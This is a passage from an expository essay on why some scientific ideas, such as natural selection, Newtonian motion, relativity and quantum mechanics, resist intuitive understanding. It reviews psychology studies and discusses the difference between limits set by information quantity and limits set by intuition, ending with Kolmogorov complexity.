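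Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* describes a subtler version of this error, in which people learn that "helpful" genes become more common but do not ask whom the genes have to help. The biologist George Williams observed that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of people. Genes for better rattles spread only if the snakes that have them leave more offspring, even though the warning may well save a hiker. The same reasoning explains why foxes seem designed to catch rabbits while rabbits seem designed to escape foxes, which would be strange if a single designer had planned both.

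Scientific training weakens the habit of seeing purpose without removing it. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, either at their own pace or with about three seconds for each. Some explanations wrongly gave natural things a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists in a hurry accepted more of these but remained accurate on the control statements, so their errors were not simply due to carelessness.

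The scientists accepted fewer false explanations based on purpose than undergraduates did, but a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. Long education may help, then, whatever the subject. The scientists' answers still suggest that early intuitions persist after training, although these scientists were not biologists and answered in three seconds, without time to reflect.

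People also tend to think that each species has a hidden essence that makes its members what they are. Shtulman cites evidence of this in children as young as four, and in Maya and Brazilian children as well as American ones. The assumption is useful in everyday life, because someone who learns that one tiger is dangerous can infer that others are too. But it makes the differences between tigers seem like unimportant departures from the true tiger, and natural selection depends on those differences.

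Someone who thinks of a species this way can easily imagine the whole species changing when it needs to, with each animal altering a little during its life or having young that are better suited to the conditions than it was. Shtulman calls this a *transformational* theory, because every member of the species transforms. Darwin's theory is *variational*, meaning that a species changes as some variants become more common and others rarer, even if no individual changes.

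The three habits often appear together. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened parts of the English countryside, and peppered moths there became darker on average. A typical wrong explanation is that "the moths had to become darker" to blend in. This treats blending in as a goal, the moths as a single thing, and their need as the cause. According to Darwin's theory, birds missed more of the moths that were already dark, so those moths left more offspring.

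### What students think Darwin said

Shtulman tested whether such answers are isolated mistakes or parts of a consistent theory. He gave 30 questions to 42 high-school and college students from a Harvard summer school, and to three biologists as a check. He asked them to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it.

In one task, participants shaded 25 outlines of moths, in five rows, to show what a collector might have caught every 25 years from 1800 to 1900. Under Darwin's theory, each row has more dark moths than the one before, but its darkest moth is no darker than the darkest in the previous row. Under the transformational theory, all the moths darken together. Of the 45 participants, 22% drew something close to the first pattern, 47% drew something close to the second, and the rest drew something ambiguous.

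Another question described woodpeckers with beaks an inch long, whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark. Shtulman asked whether a chick was more likely to have a longer beak than its parents, a shorter one, or neither. The correct answer is that neither is more likely, because mutations are random with respect to what the bird needs. While 42% gave this answer and reason, 36% expected a longer beak because the birds needed one.

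He also asked which explanation of a basketball team's improvement was most like Darwin's explanation of adaptation. About half chose the correct answer, that more people had tried out for the same number of places. The others chose explanations in which the players themselves changed, for example by growing taller or practising harder.

A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups. All three biologists but only eight of the 42 students reasoned consistently as Darwin did. Nineteen students reasoned just as consistently from the transformational theory. The other 15 had learned that the fittest survive and that offspring do not inherit traits their parents acquired during life. They did better than the transformational group on questions that used those ideas directly, but scored about the same on the other four topics.

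This consistency suggests that the students had not just forgotten some facts, which would have produced scattered errors. The sample was small, but larger tests have found similar mistakes. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* reports that when students were asked where variation in the body size of lizards comes from, only 33.7% chose random genetic change and sexual recombination. The wrong options included the idea that the lizards needed to change to survive.

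Poor teaching is part of the problem. Shtulman (2016) cites a finding that 60% of American biology teachers avoid evolution as much as possible and 12% advocate creationism. A student who has never heard the theory is uninformed, and has not reached any limit on understanding. But in the earlier study, only nine of the 19 students with a transformational theory said no class or book had adequately explained natural selection to them.

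### Ten minutes with a picture book

Schools in the United States usually don't teach the full theory of natural selection until students are 13 or older, partly because it seems too complicated for young children. Kelemen and her colleagues suspected that this delay gives intuitive theories time to take hold. They wrote a ten-page picture book about pilosas, invented mammals that use their trunks to catch insects. Some pilosas have wide trunks and others have thin ones. When the climate changes, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels, where only thin trunks can reach them. Pilosas with thin trunks eat better, live longer and have more young, who inherit thin trunks. Eventually almost all pilosas have thin trunks.

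The book took ten minutes to read aloud, and the researchers avoided any wording that suggested purpose or effort. Before and after the reading, they asked each child to explain how an animal population had changed. They counted a child as understanding natural selection only if she knew most of the relevant facts, explained the change by differences in survival, and did not suggest that individual animals had transformed.

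Among 28 children aged five and six, 11% met this standard before the reading and 54% afterwards. Among 33 children aged seven and eight, the figure rose from about 42% to 90%, and 79% could apply the explanation to an unfamiliar animal. Three months later, the researchers retested 44 of the children and found no significant decline.

A second experiment with 32 other children used a harder story, in which the change took many generations. None of the younger children met the standard beforehand, but 82% did afterwards, and 51% could apply the idea to a new animal. Among the older children, the share who met the standard rose from 37% to 100%.

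There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions several times. Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) note in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* that the work took place in a laboratory. The book covered only change within a species, while Shtulman's test included extinction and the origin of new species. Even so, if many five-year-olds can follow the basic argument in ten minutes, adults probably don't misread it because it contains too much information.

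### The good of the group

Professional biologists have made a related mistake. In the mid-twentieth century, many explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed this idea at length in 1962. He proposed that animals gather partly to gauge how crowded they are, and breed less when their numbers threaten the food supply. In his account, groups without this restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and restrained groups would replace them.

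The difficulty is that unrestrained birds spread within a restrained group. Imagine a flock in which 99 pairs raise three chicks each and one pair raises four. Suppose chicks inherit their parents' habit and all have the same chance of surviving to breed. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation, so after 16 generations about half the flock is unrestrained. This happens even if food is running out, because the chicks of restrained parents starve just as often as the others. Restraint would last only if unrestrained groups died out and restrained ones replaced them fast enough to outweigh this change. A few unrestrained birds arriving from elsewhere would start the change again.

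Williams, who made the remark about rattlesnakes, gave the best-known reply in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that individuals are replaced so much faster than groups that selection between groups is usually too weak to overcome selection within them. He concluded that biologists should say a trait evolved for the good of the group only when a simpler explanation fails. For example, a herd of deer can become fast simply because faster deer are more likely to escape predators.

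The same reasoning gives another explanation of why animals do not breed as fast as they can. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that a bird with too many chicks cannot feed them all, and may end up with fewer surviving chicks than a bird that laid fewer eggs. Laying a moderate number of eggs can therefore leave a bird with the most surviving offspring, regardless of the effect on the flock.

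Biologists still argue about how much selection between groups matters, and Williams did not show that it is impossible. In the 1970s, Michael Wade imposed it on flour beetles by repeatedly founding new populations from the smallest existing ones. The populations became smaller, partly because the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and young. Someone designing a way to limit a population would probably have thought of smaller families first. Yudkowsky writes that amateurs typically make the error of thinking about how they would design an organism and then looking for reasons why evolution would have done the same.

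### Accepting a theory one has misread

A person may believe in natural selection but misunderstand it. In Shtulman's study, 12 of the 19 students with a transformational theory endorsed Darwin's theory, and one of the 11 participants who understood natural selection denied that evolution had happened. Those who understood natural selection were no more likely than the others to call it the best explanation of adaptation. Shtulman cites three earlier studies that also found no significant correlation between understanding and belief.

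Small studies can miss a weak relationship, however. In 2018, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues reported that among about 1,100 American adults they surveyed, those who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it, even after the researchers allowed for religion and politics. Understanding and acceptance seem related, but loosely enough that many people have one without the other.

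Religion strongly influences whether people accept evolution. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of American adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Another 34% said that humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said that they evolved without it. People's answers also depend on whether they can immediately say that God played a part in evolution. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked some Americans first whether humans had evolved, and then whether God had played a part. It asked others both in a single question. In the first group, 31% said that humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18% in the second. Among white evangelical Protestants, the figures were 66% and 38%.

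Many religious people apparently deny evolution when a question is worded so that agreeing might seem to deny God, but accept it when the wording lets them affirm both. The change in wording cannot have changed how well they understood biology. Lombrozo, Shtulman and Weisberg (2006), in *The Intelligent Design controversy*, add that Intelligent Design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, owes its appeal as much to misconceptions about science and morality as to misconceptions about evolution.

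### Unwilling or unable

This evidence supports an objection to treating natural selection as an example of the intuition limit. People may be able to understand the theory well but resist it because it threatens their religion or their place in a community.

That would explain much of the disbelief, but not why so many people who accept the theory misread it. The 12 students who endorsed Darwin while holding a transformational theory had no obvious reason to resist him, and neither did Wynne-Edwards, an evolutionary biologist. Young children also explain nature by purposes, and the scientists who accepted more false purpose-based explanations when rushed had nothing to gain by it.

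The habits of thought are just as poor an explanation of who rejects evolution. In *So That's Why Evolution Is in Trouble*, Begley reports that the psychologists Paul Bloom and Deena Weisberg argue that resistance to some scientific ideas comes largely from childhood patterns of thinking that persist into adulthood. But Begley also observes that rejection of evolution seems more common in the United States than in Europe or East Asia. If children everywhere share these patterns, the patterns alone cannot explain a difference between countries.

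Motive and intuition may still reinforce each other. In Shtulman's study, students with a transformational theory rated their belief in God at 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.3 for those who understood Darwin. Religious students may have learned less about evolution, or a strong tendency to see purpose may make both God and the transformational theory more convincing. A single survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

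People therefore misread natural selection mainly because it is unintuitive, but they often reject it for other reasons. Better explanations could help a student who accepts evolution but thinks that woodpeckers grow the beaks they need. They may do little to change the mind of a student who understands the theory and rejects it on religious grounds.

### Were older scientists slower to accept Darwin?

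The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Darwin had similarly placed his hopes in young naturalists. If long familiarity with an old theory makes a new one harder to believe, older scientists should have been slower to accept evolution.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 with a sample of 67 scientists from Darwin's time. According to the blog Nintil, 50 of them had accepted the theory within ten years of its publication. Those who accepted it were 39.6 years old on average, compared with 48.1 for those who didn't. But ages varied widely in both groups, and age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted the theory, older scientists took no longer to do so than younger ones.

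Nintil also describes a larger study of 28 controversies and nearly 4,000 scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support a new idea, but the effect of age varied greatly between controversies. Age may have a more consistent effect on what scientists produce than on whether they accept someone else's discovery. Pittwire (2026) reports a study of 12.5 million scientists, who became less likely with age to write papers that displaced earlier work and more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways.

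Planck's remark therefore poorly describes how biologists came to accept evolution. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the same point, noting that Darwin's colleagues accepted the heart of his ideas soon after the *Origin* appeared. But they accepted that species evolve sooner than they accepted his explanation of how. Into the 1920s, biologists were still proposing transformational theories, in which species changed through inner laws of growth or the chemistry of their cells.

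## Physical theories that work but do not feel right

Newton's first law of motion states that an object keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed unless a force acts on it. The law is even shorter than the theory of natural selection, and people misunderstand it in a similar way. Relativity and quantum mechanics conflict much more sharply with everyday expectations, yet engineers rely on both. Physics is therefore a good way to test how far training can change what people find intuitive.

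### A ball in a curved tube

Under Newton's first law, a moving object needs no force to keep it going. Everyday experience seems to contradict this, because a box slides across the floor only while someone pushes it, and a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling. But friction and air resistance are forces too, and they slow the box and the bicycle. Without them, the box would keep moving for ever after a single push.

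Some medieval scholars turned the everyday belief into a theory that the thrower's hand gives a stone an *impetus*, a kind of internal force that gradually runs out. In 1980, the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green reported signs of a similar belief among 47 students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 15 of them had never taken a physics course, 22 had taken one in high school, and 10 had taken at least one in college. The students looked at diagrams of balls moving along curves and drew the path each ball would take once nothing forced it to curve.

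The correct path was a straight line in every problem, but 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string and then released. In interviews, some students said that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would eventually wear off. Students who just didn't know the answer would have had no reason to agree on a curved path.

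People hold this belief less firmly than their drawings suggest. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) found that adults picked out the correct path more accurately when they saw the ball move than when they saw still pictures. People also tend to draw a straight path when asked about water leaving a coiled garden hose. They seem to go wrong mainly when reasoning about an unfamiliar case from a diagram.

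Belief in impetus may also have become less common. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, put almost the same question to 214 students at American universities after lessons on force and motion. A smaller share drew curved paths than in 1980, even though the researchers counted every curve as a sign of impetus. The share also varied between groups of students. All the courses drew on research into how students learn physics, so better teaching may explain the change. Today's students may also start with different ideas, or people may have read too much into the 1980 study, which had 47 students.

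### Lectures and active lessons

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) compares ways of teaching Newton's laws. Hake collected results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses, who took a multiple-choice test of basic concepts before and after the course. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Hake notes that students who reason from everyday beliefs may score lower, because the test's designers based the wrong options on interviews with students.

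He measured each course by the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

gain = (average score after − average score before) / (100 − average score before)

For example, a class that rose from 40% to 54% would have a gain of 14/60, or 0.23. This was the average for the 14 traditional courses, in which students mostly listened to lectures. In the other 48 courses, students actively worked through questions and got immediate feedback from one another or the teacher. Their average gain was 0.48, which would take the same class from 40% to 69%. None of the traditional courses reached a gain of 0.3, while 41 of the 48 active ones did.

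Hake had asked teachers to send him their results, and those with good results were probably more likely to reply. *Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) was a much larger review. It gathered published results for about 45,000 students and also found significantly higher gains in active courses. Neither class size nor the students' average score before the course made a difference. The review had a similar weakness to Hake's, because researchers may not publish disappointing gains.

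Much of the difficulty of Newton's laws therefore depends on how people learn them. Even so, students in Hake's active courses achieved on average only about half the possible improvement, although the laws are short. Von Korff and colleagues add that many students who do well on tests of calculation still have trouble with conceptual questions, such as what would happen to a ball.

### Clocks in orbit

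Satellite navigation depends on the fact that time passes at different rates in different places, which almost nobody can picture. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, a moving clock runs slower than one at rest. According to his general theory, a clock runs faster the farther it is from a large mass such as the earth. American GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up at about 3.9 kilometres per second, so both effects apply to their clocks.

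For a circular orbit, the two effects combine into a short formula. If we ignore small corrections, such as one for the earth's rotation, a satellite's clock gains on a clock on the ground by the fraction

(GM/c²) × (1/R − 1/r − 1/(2r)).

Here R is the radius of the earth (6,371 kilometres), r is the radius of the orbit (26,560 kilometres), and GM/c² is a length that depends on the earth's mass, about 4.43 millimetres. The first two terms in the bracket give the effect of gravity, and the last gives the effect of speed. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, weaker gravity makes the satellite's clock gain 45.7 microseconds and its speed makes it lose 7.2. The net gain is 38.5 microseconds, which people usually quote as 38.

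A receiver finds its distance from a satellite by measuring how long a radio signal takes to arrive. The signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error that grows by 38.5 microseconds a day would add about 11.5 kilometres to the distance error each day.

This is not quite the error in position, although people often say it is. A receiver's own clock is cheap and inaccurate, so the receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to calculate its clock error along with its position. If every satellite's clock were wrong by the same amount, the receiver would include that amount in its own clock error, and the position would hardly change. But if controllers had last set one satellite's clock a day after the others, the error in its measured distance would differ from the others' by 11.5 kilometres, and the position could be wrong by kilometres. Engineers avoid the problem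 by adjusting the clocks before launch to tick slightly slow.

Someone who knows the formula can also predict how clocks would run in a different orbit. Closer to the earth, a satellite moves faster and its clock gains less from weaker gravity. The two effects cancel when r is 1.5 times R, about 3,200 kilometres up. The International Space Station orbits far below that height, so its clocks run slower than clocks on the ground. A person can work this out and still feel that there must be a single correct time for everyone.

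Boudry and colleagues write that after years of practice, specialists in general relativity can acquire a more intuitive feel for time dilation and curved space-time. It helps that general relativity still describes the world with definite quantities, such as where an object is and how fast it is moving, while quantum mechanics does not.

### Two paths to one detector

Suppose a source fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, and a small detector sits behind the barrier. When only one slit is open, whether left or right, 1% of the electrons reach the detector. When both are open, anywhere from 0% to 4% reach it, depending on where the detector is, although one would expect 2%.

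Physicists calculate the probability of detecting an electron by giving each path an *amplitude*, a complex number that can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. The probability is the square of the arrow's length, so an arrow of length 0.1 gives a probability of 0.01, or 1%. When both slits are open and nothing records which one the electron uses, physicists place the two arrows tip to tail, draw a new arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second, and square its length.

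If the two arrows point the same way, the new arrow has length 0.2 and the probability is 0.2², or 4%. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the probability is zero. For any angle θ between them, the probability is

0.1² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × cos θ.

The angle depends on how much longer one path is than the other. Electrons have a wavelength, and the arrow makes one full turn for every wavelength of extra distance.

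| Extra distance, in wavelengths | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the arrows | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
| Chance of detection | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called *interference*. The chance averages 2% over all angles, so the second slit lets through as many electrons as one would expect, but they arrive in different places. In the last column, opening a second slit keeps electrons away from a spot they could reach through either slit alone. With ordinary probabilities, a second way for something to happen cannot make it less likely. If a device records which slit each electron uses, the term with cos θ disappears and the chance returns to 2%.

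Anyone who can add arrows can follow this calculation and predict what would happen if someone blocked a slit or moved the detector. It is much harder to say what the electron does on the way. Water waves also cancel, but a water wave passes through both gaps and spreads out, while each electron arrives at a single point. Boudry and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on quantum theory, as saying that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

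### What physicists think the theory describes

In 2025, the journal *Nature* e-mailed a survey to over 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving quantum mechanics, and opened it to people at a meeting for the theory's centenary. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the results from more than 1,100 replies. Asked whether an unobserved electron in a double-slit experiment passes through both slits, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless.

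They also disagreed about the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, from which physicists calculate the amplitudes. It was something real to 36% of them, a useful tool to 47%, and a description of subjective beliefs about experimental results to 8%. Asked for the best interpretation of the theory as a whole, they split as follows:

| Interpretation | Its account of measurement | Support |
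|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The particle has no definite properties until someone measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wavefunction describes information, and measuring changes what the observer knows | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | The particle always follows a definite path, guided by a wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction sometimes settles into one state by itself, with no need for a measurement | 4% |

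Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. Those who chose the same interpretation often disagreed about what it meant. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction was real and 63% said it was only information. The physicist Renato Renner concludes that many researchers use the theory without thinking deeply about its meaning. He sees nothing wrong with that, saying "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me."

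Fewer than one in ten of the people *Nature* e-mailed replied, and those with strong views on interpretation were probably the most likely to do so. Still, CERN Courier reports survey results in which physicists at every career stage held a variety of views, so the disagreement does not seem to be limited to older physicists.

Limits on intuition explain at most part of this disagreement. The interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so experiments have given physicists little reason to choose between them. Physicists might disagree just as much if all five were easy to imagine. Still, intuition probably affects which one a person prefers. Sean Carroll, a physicist who defends many worlds, grants that it demands a dramatic readjustment of our intuitions and thinks we should expect this of a fundamental theory. Others consider it a reason to prefer a different interpretation.

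### Early intuitions under time pressure

A physicist who now finds a theory natural may have lost the intuition that conflicted with it, or may have learned to overrule that intuition. Overruling it should take time, and several psychologists have tried to measure the delay.

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Half of the statements agreed with early intuitions ("The moon revolves around the Earth"), and half conflicted with them ("The Earth revolves around the sun"). The two kinds used similar wording so that the conflicting statements would not take longer to judge simply because they were harder to read.

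The students took 3.3 seconds on average when science and intuition agreed and 3.8 seconds when they conflicted. They were also less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. In mechanics, they got only 50% of these right, no better than chance, so many of them had probably never properly learned the physics. But even among correct answers, the students were slower on the conflicting mechanics statements, so intuition still seemed to interfere when they knew the right answer.

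The pair's full study, published in 2012, had 150 undergraduate participants, according to Occidental College. It covered 50 concepts and found signs of conflict for 86% of them.

Knowing the science for decades does not seem to remove the conflict. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same task to 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The older adults were just as accurate as the students, but the conflicting statements slowed them more. Even the ten science professors among them showed a delay. However, most of the statements lay outside any one professor's field. A biologist, for example, may think about the motion of bullets no more often than anyone else.

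In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to reduce the conflict by teaching. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. The students correctly judged 81% of the conflicting statements on their topic, such as those about whether air has weight, before the lesson and 92% after it. They also answered faster afterwards, but they sped up just as much on the topic they had not studied, so the extra speed came from practice with the task. Conflicting statements still took them about a tenth of a second longer than the others.

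Brain scans fit this account but offer only limited support for it. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes an experiment in which students judged drawings of electric circuits, some of which showed common misconceptions. When judging the drawings with misconceptions, expert students had more activity in brain areas that researchers associate with suppressing a response. The same areas are active during many kinds of difficult thinking, so the scans alone cannot show that the experts were suppressing an old belief about circuits. The timing results are also not fully consistent. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* found lower accuracy on conflicting statements, but a significant delay for only one of the two kinds.

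Perhaps the most striking result comes from a memory experiment described in Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* Expert physicists watched moving objects vanish and then had to recall where each object had been. They typically remembered it as slightly farther along its path than it was, and their errors fitted the medieval impetus theory better than Newton's, although they had surely not believed in impetus for years.

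### An intelligible world or intelligible theories

In the seventeenth century, many scientists thought that understanding nature meant explaining it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's theory of gravity did not fit this ideal. His law described the sun's pull on the earth across 150 million kilometres of almost empty space, but he had no mechanism for the pull. In a letter of 1693, Newton himself wrote that it was absurd to think one body could act on another at a distance with nothing in between.

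The linguist Noam Chomsky argues in *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) that scientists lowered their aims as a result. They had hoped to find that the world itself was intelligible, but after Newton they settled for intelligible theories about it. Chomsky thinks the older standard came from common sense, which is part of human nature and does not change when physics does. On this view, physicists stopped asking how the sun could pull on the earth without ever having understood it. He counts the question among the mysteries that may lie beyond human minds.

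De Regt proposes in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Whether they can do this depends partly on the theory and partly on skills they can learn. He also points out that scientists' standards have changed. Many of Newton's contemporaries found action at a distance unintelligible, but during the eighteenth century it became so familiar that some physicists used it to explain why solid bodies resist contact. In the nineteenth century, although human brains had not changed, many physicists again preferred explanations in which forces pass through something between the bodies.

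Boudry and colleagues describe ways physicists acquire such skills, including metaphor, which lets people apply what they know about one thing to another. Ernest Rutherford compared electrons around a nucleus to planets around the sun. The picture of the solar system he relied on had once seemed bizarre itself, and Newton had made it easier to accept by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Even a wrong picture can help students, who later learn where the planetary atom fails and replace it with something better.

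Mathematics can also make an odd result look familiar. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Most of this principle is true of any wave, so someone who has worked with ordinary waves for years already knows it. A short pulse of sound contains a wide range of wavelengths, and a wave with a single exact wavelength would have to go on for ever. The specifically quantum part is that a particle's wavelength determines its momentum.

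With practice, physicists rely less on exact calculation. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while experts often know roughly what answer to expect and sense when a conclusion is wrong, sometimes without being able to say why. This is almost exactly what de Regt means by intelligibility.

The experiments on trained people suggest that learning adds new intuitions without deleting the old ones. This counts against an optimistic claim by Boudry and colleagues, that ideas contrary to common sense become easier with familiarity. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that the motion of the earth once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now. But more than four and a half centuries after Copernicus, students still hesitated before agreeing that the earth goes round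 the sun, even though the idea no longer shocks people.

Chomsky is therefore probably right that common sense survives an education in physics, but this does not mean that people who keep their common sense cannot understand gravity. A physicist can explain why the earth would fly off for good if the sun suddenly lost two-thirds of its mass, even if she hesitates briefly or feels that the sun ought to need something to pull with. She understands the earth's orbit by the definition of understanding as an ability, though it may never feel as natural to her as one ball knocking into another.

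Chomsky's description fits quantum mechanics much better. Physicists use the theory with great skill but have no agreed account of the world it describes. The timing experiments cannot show whether human intuition is the cause, because participants judged statements from school science and none about amplitudes. In *Nature*'s survey, 58% of respondents thought that experimental results would help decide between the interpretations. If experiments ruled out all but one interpretation, and physicists who accepted the evidence still could not believe the remaining one, that would be an intuition limit.

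## Telling the two limits apart, with mathematical proof as the test

Quantum mechanics can also defeat people by sheer quantity. An exact description of the spins of 50 interacting electrons can need 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about a million billion numbers, all of them as hard to picture as the arrows at the two slits. The amount of information and the strangeness of the explanation can vary separately, which gives four cases:

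| Information | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Expected | A torch goes out because its battery is flat |
| Little | Unexpected | Switching doors doubles the chance of winning in the Monty Hall problem |
| Much | Expected | One cancelled train delays hundreds of others across a country |
| Much | Unexpected | Interference between 2⁵⁰ amplitudes determines how 50 electrons behave |

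Anyone can understand the torch without help. A railway controller can explain any single delay by a late crew or an occupied platform, but cannot follow all the delays at once. A student of the electrons faces both too much information and unintuitive explanations, and solving one problem would leave the other.

### What helps

You can tell which limit someone has reached by what helps them. More time, written notes and helpers relieve the quantity limit, while new concepts and practice relieve the intuition limit. Most people can do a long multiplication if they have paper. Vos Savant's critics had paper, colleagues and as much time as they liked, and hundreds of people with PhDs still wrote to her with the wrong answer. They needed a different way of looking at the same small amount of evidence.

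The two limits often lead to different mistakes too. Halford's participants lost their place in the four-way problems and knew it. Many students made the same mistake when they drew a ball curving out of a tube, and some gave a reason for it.

The test works best when a helper adds only time or memory. A tutor who spends an hour with a student may also teach a new concept, and concepts help with too much information as well as with unintuitive explanations. A chess master, for example, can take in a whole board because he sees the pieces in familiar groups, or chunks. The test also assumes that someone has a correct explanation to teach.

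### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Sometimes people fail to understand a system because nobody has found the explanation. This can look like either limit, because they have a lot of data and can't make sense of it. Jonas and Kording deliberately created this situation in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a system whose explanation they already knew.

Their system was the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. A simulator based on this wiring could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it showed the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

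Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviour. They disabled one transistor at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of injuries, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for some games but not others. Each transistor only helps with some simple job, such as adding two numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

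Other standard methods were just as misleading. The activity of five transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them does not explain what the chip does with the information it reads.

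Most computer science students learn the explanation that these methods missed. The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. A decoder switches on the circuits for that job, and the chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. Each circuit consists of smaller ones, and someone who knows what a circuit does can ignore the transistors inside it.

Students can follow this explanation and believe it easily, so neither limit was the obstacle. Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more would not have helped. But they had simulated only the games starting up, and they suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Better experiments might therefore have led them to the explanation.

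An older joke about whether a biologist could fix a radio inspired the study. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells it. The biologist collects a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each and records what happens. The engineer traces the parts, draws a circuit diagram, and then understands the radio. Jonas and Kording had a perfect circuit diagram, but their methods got little from it. The engineer also knows what an amplifier looks like and what it is for, which a diagram doesn't show.

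With an intuition limit, someone can already state the explanation. A missing explanation is easy to mistake for an intuition limit because a new concept would solve both problems.

### Are the two limits really one?

There is a good argument that the intuition limit is a form of the quantity limit. The length of an explanation depends on the concepts used to express it. A beginner may need a chapter to understand what a physicist means by "time dilation". On this view, an unintuitive explanation is one that becomes long when written out in concepts the reader already has.

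Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, helps to make the argument exact, because that length depends on the programming language. Let K_A(x) be the complexity of a string x in language A, and K_B(x) its complexity in language B. The *invariance theorem* says that if each language can express every possible computation, there is a number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

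The proof uses a translator, written in A, that reads any program in B and runs it. If the translator is t bits long, then the translator followed by the shortest B program for x is a program in A that prints x, so K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + t. A translator in the other direction, s bits long, gives K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + s. The number c is the larger of t and s. Neither translator depends on x, so K_A(x) and K_B(x) never differ by more than c, however long x is.

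For people, the translator is something like a course. Suppose a textbook takes 200 pages to teach amplitudes, and then two pages for each result. A newcomer needs 202 pages to reach the first result, but 100 results take 400 pages, or four pages each. The theory seems very long at first and seems shorter with use. This fits how experts in quantum mechanics come to see at once what beginners have to calculate.

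The theorem does not guarantee that c is small, so the translator might make up almost all of the length of a single short explanation. A more serious problem for the argument is that the best examples of the intuition limit need hardly any translation. The Monty Hall proof has three cases and uses nothing more technical than doors, goats and a probability of one third. Many five-year-olds could follow natural selection after hearing a ten-page picture book.

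Surprise would add little to an explanation's length even if we counted expectations towards it. An efficient code gives likely messages short descriptions and unlikely messages long ones, so a message with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If someone thinks a theory has one chance in a million of being true, telling her that it is true takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. At ten bits per second, that would add two seconds to the lesson, but Erdős needed much longer than that to accept that he should switch doors.

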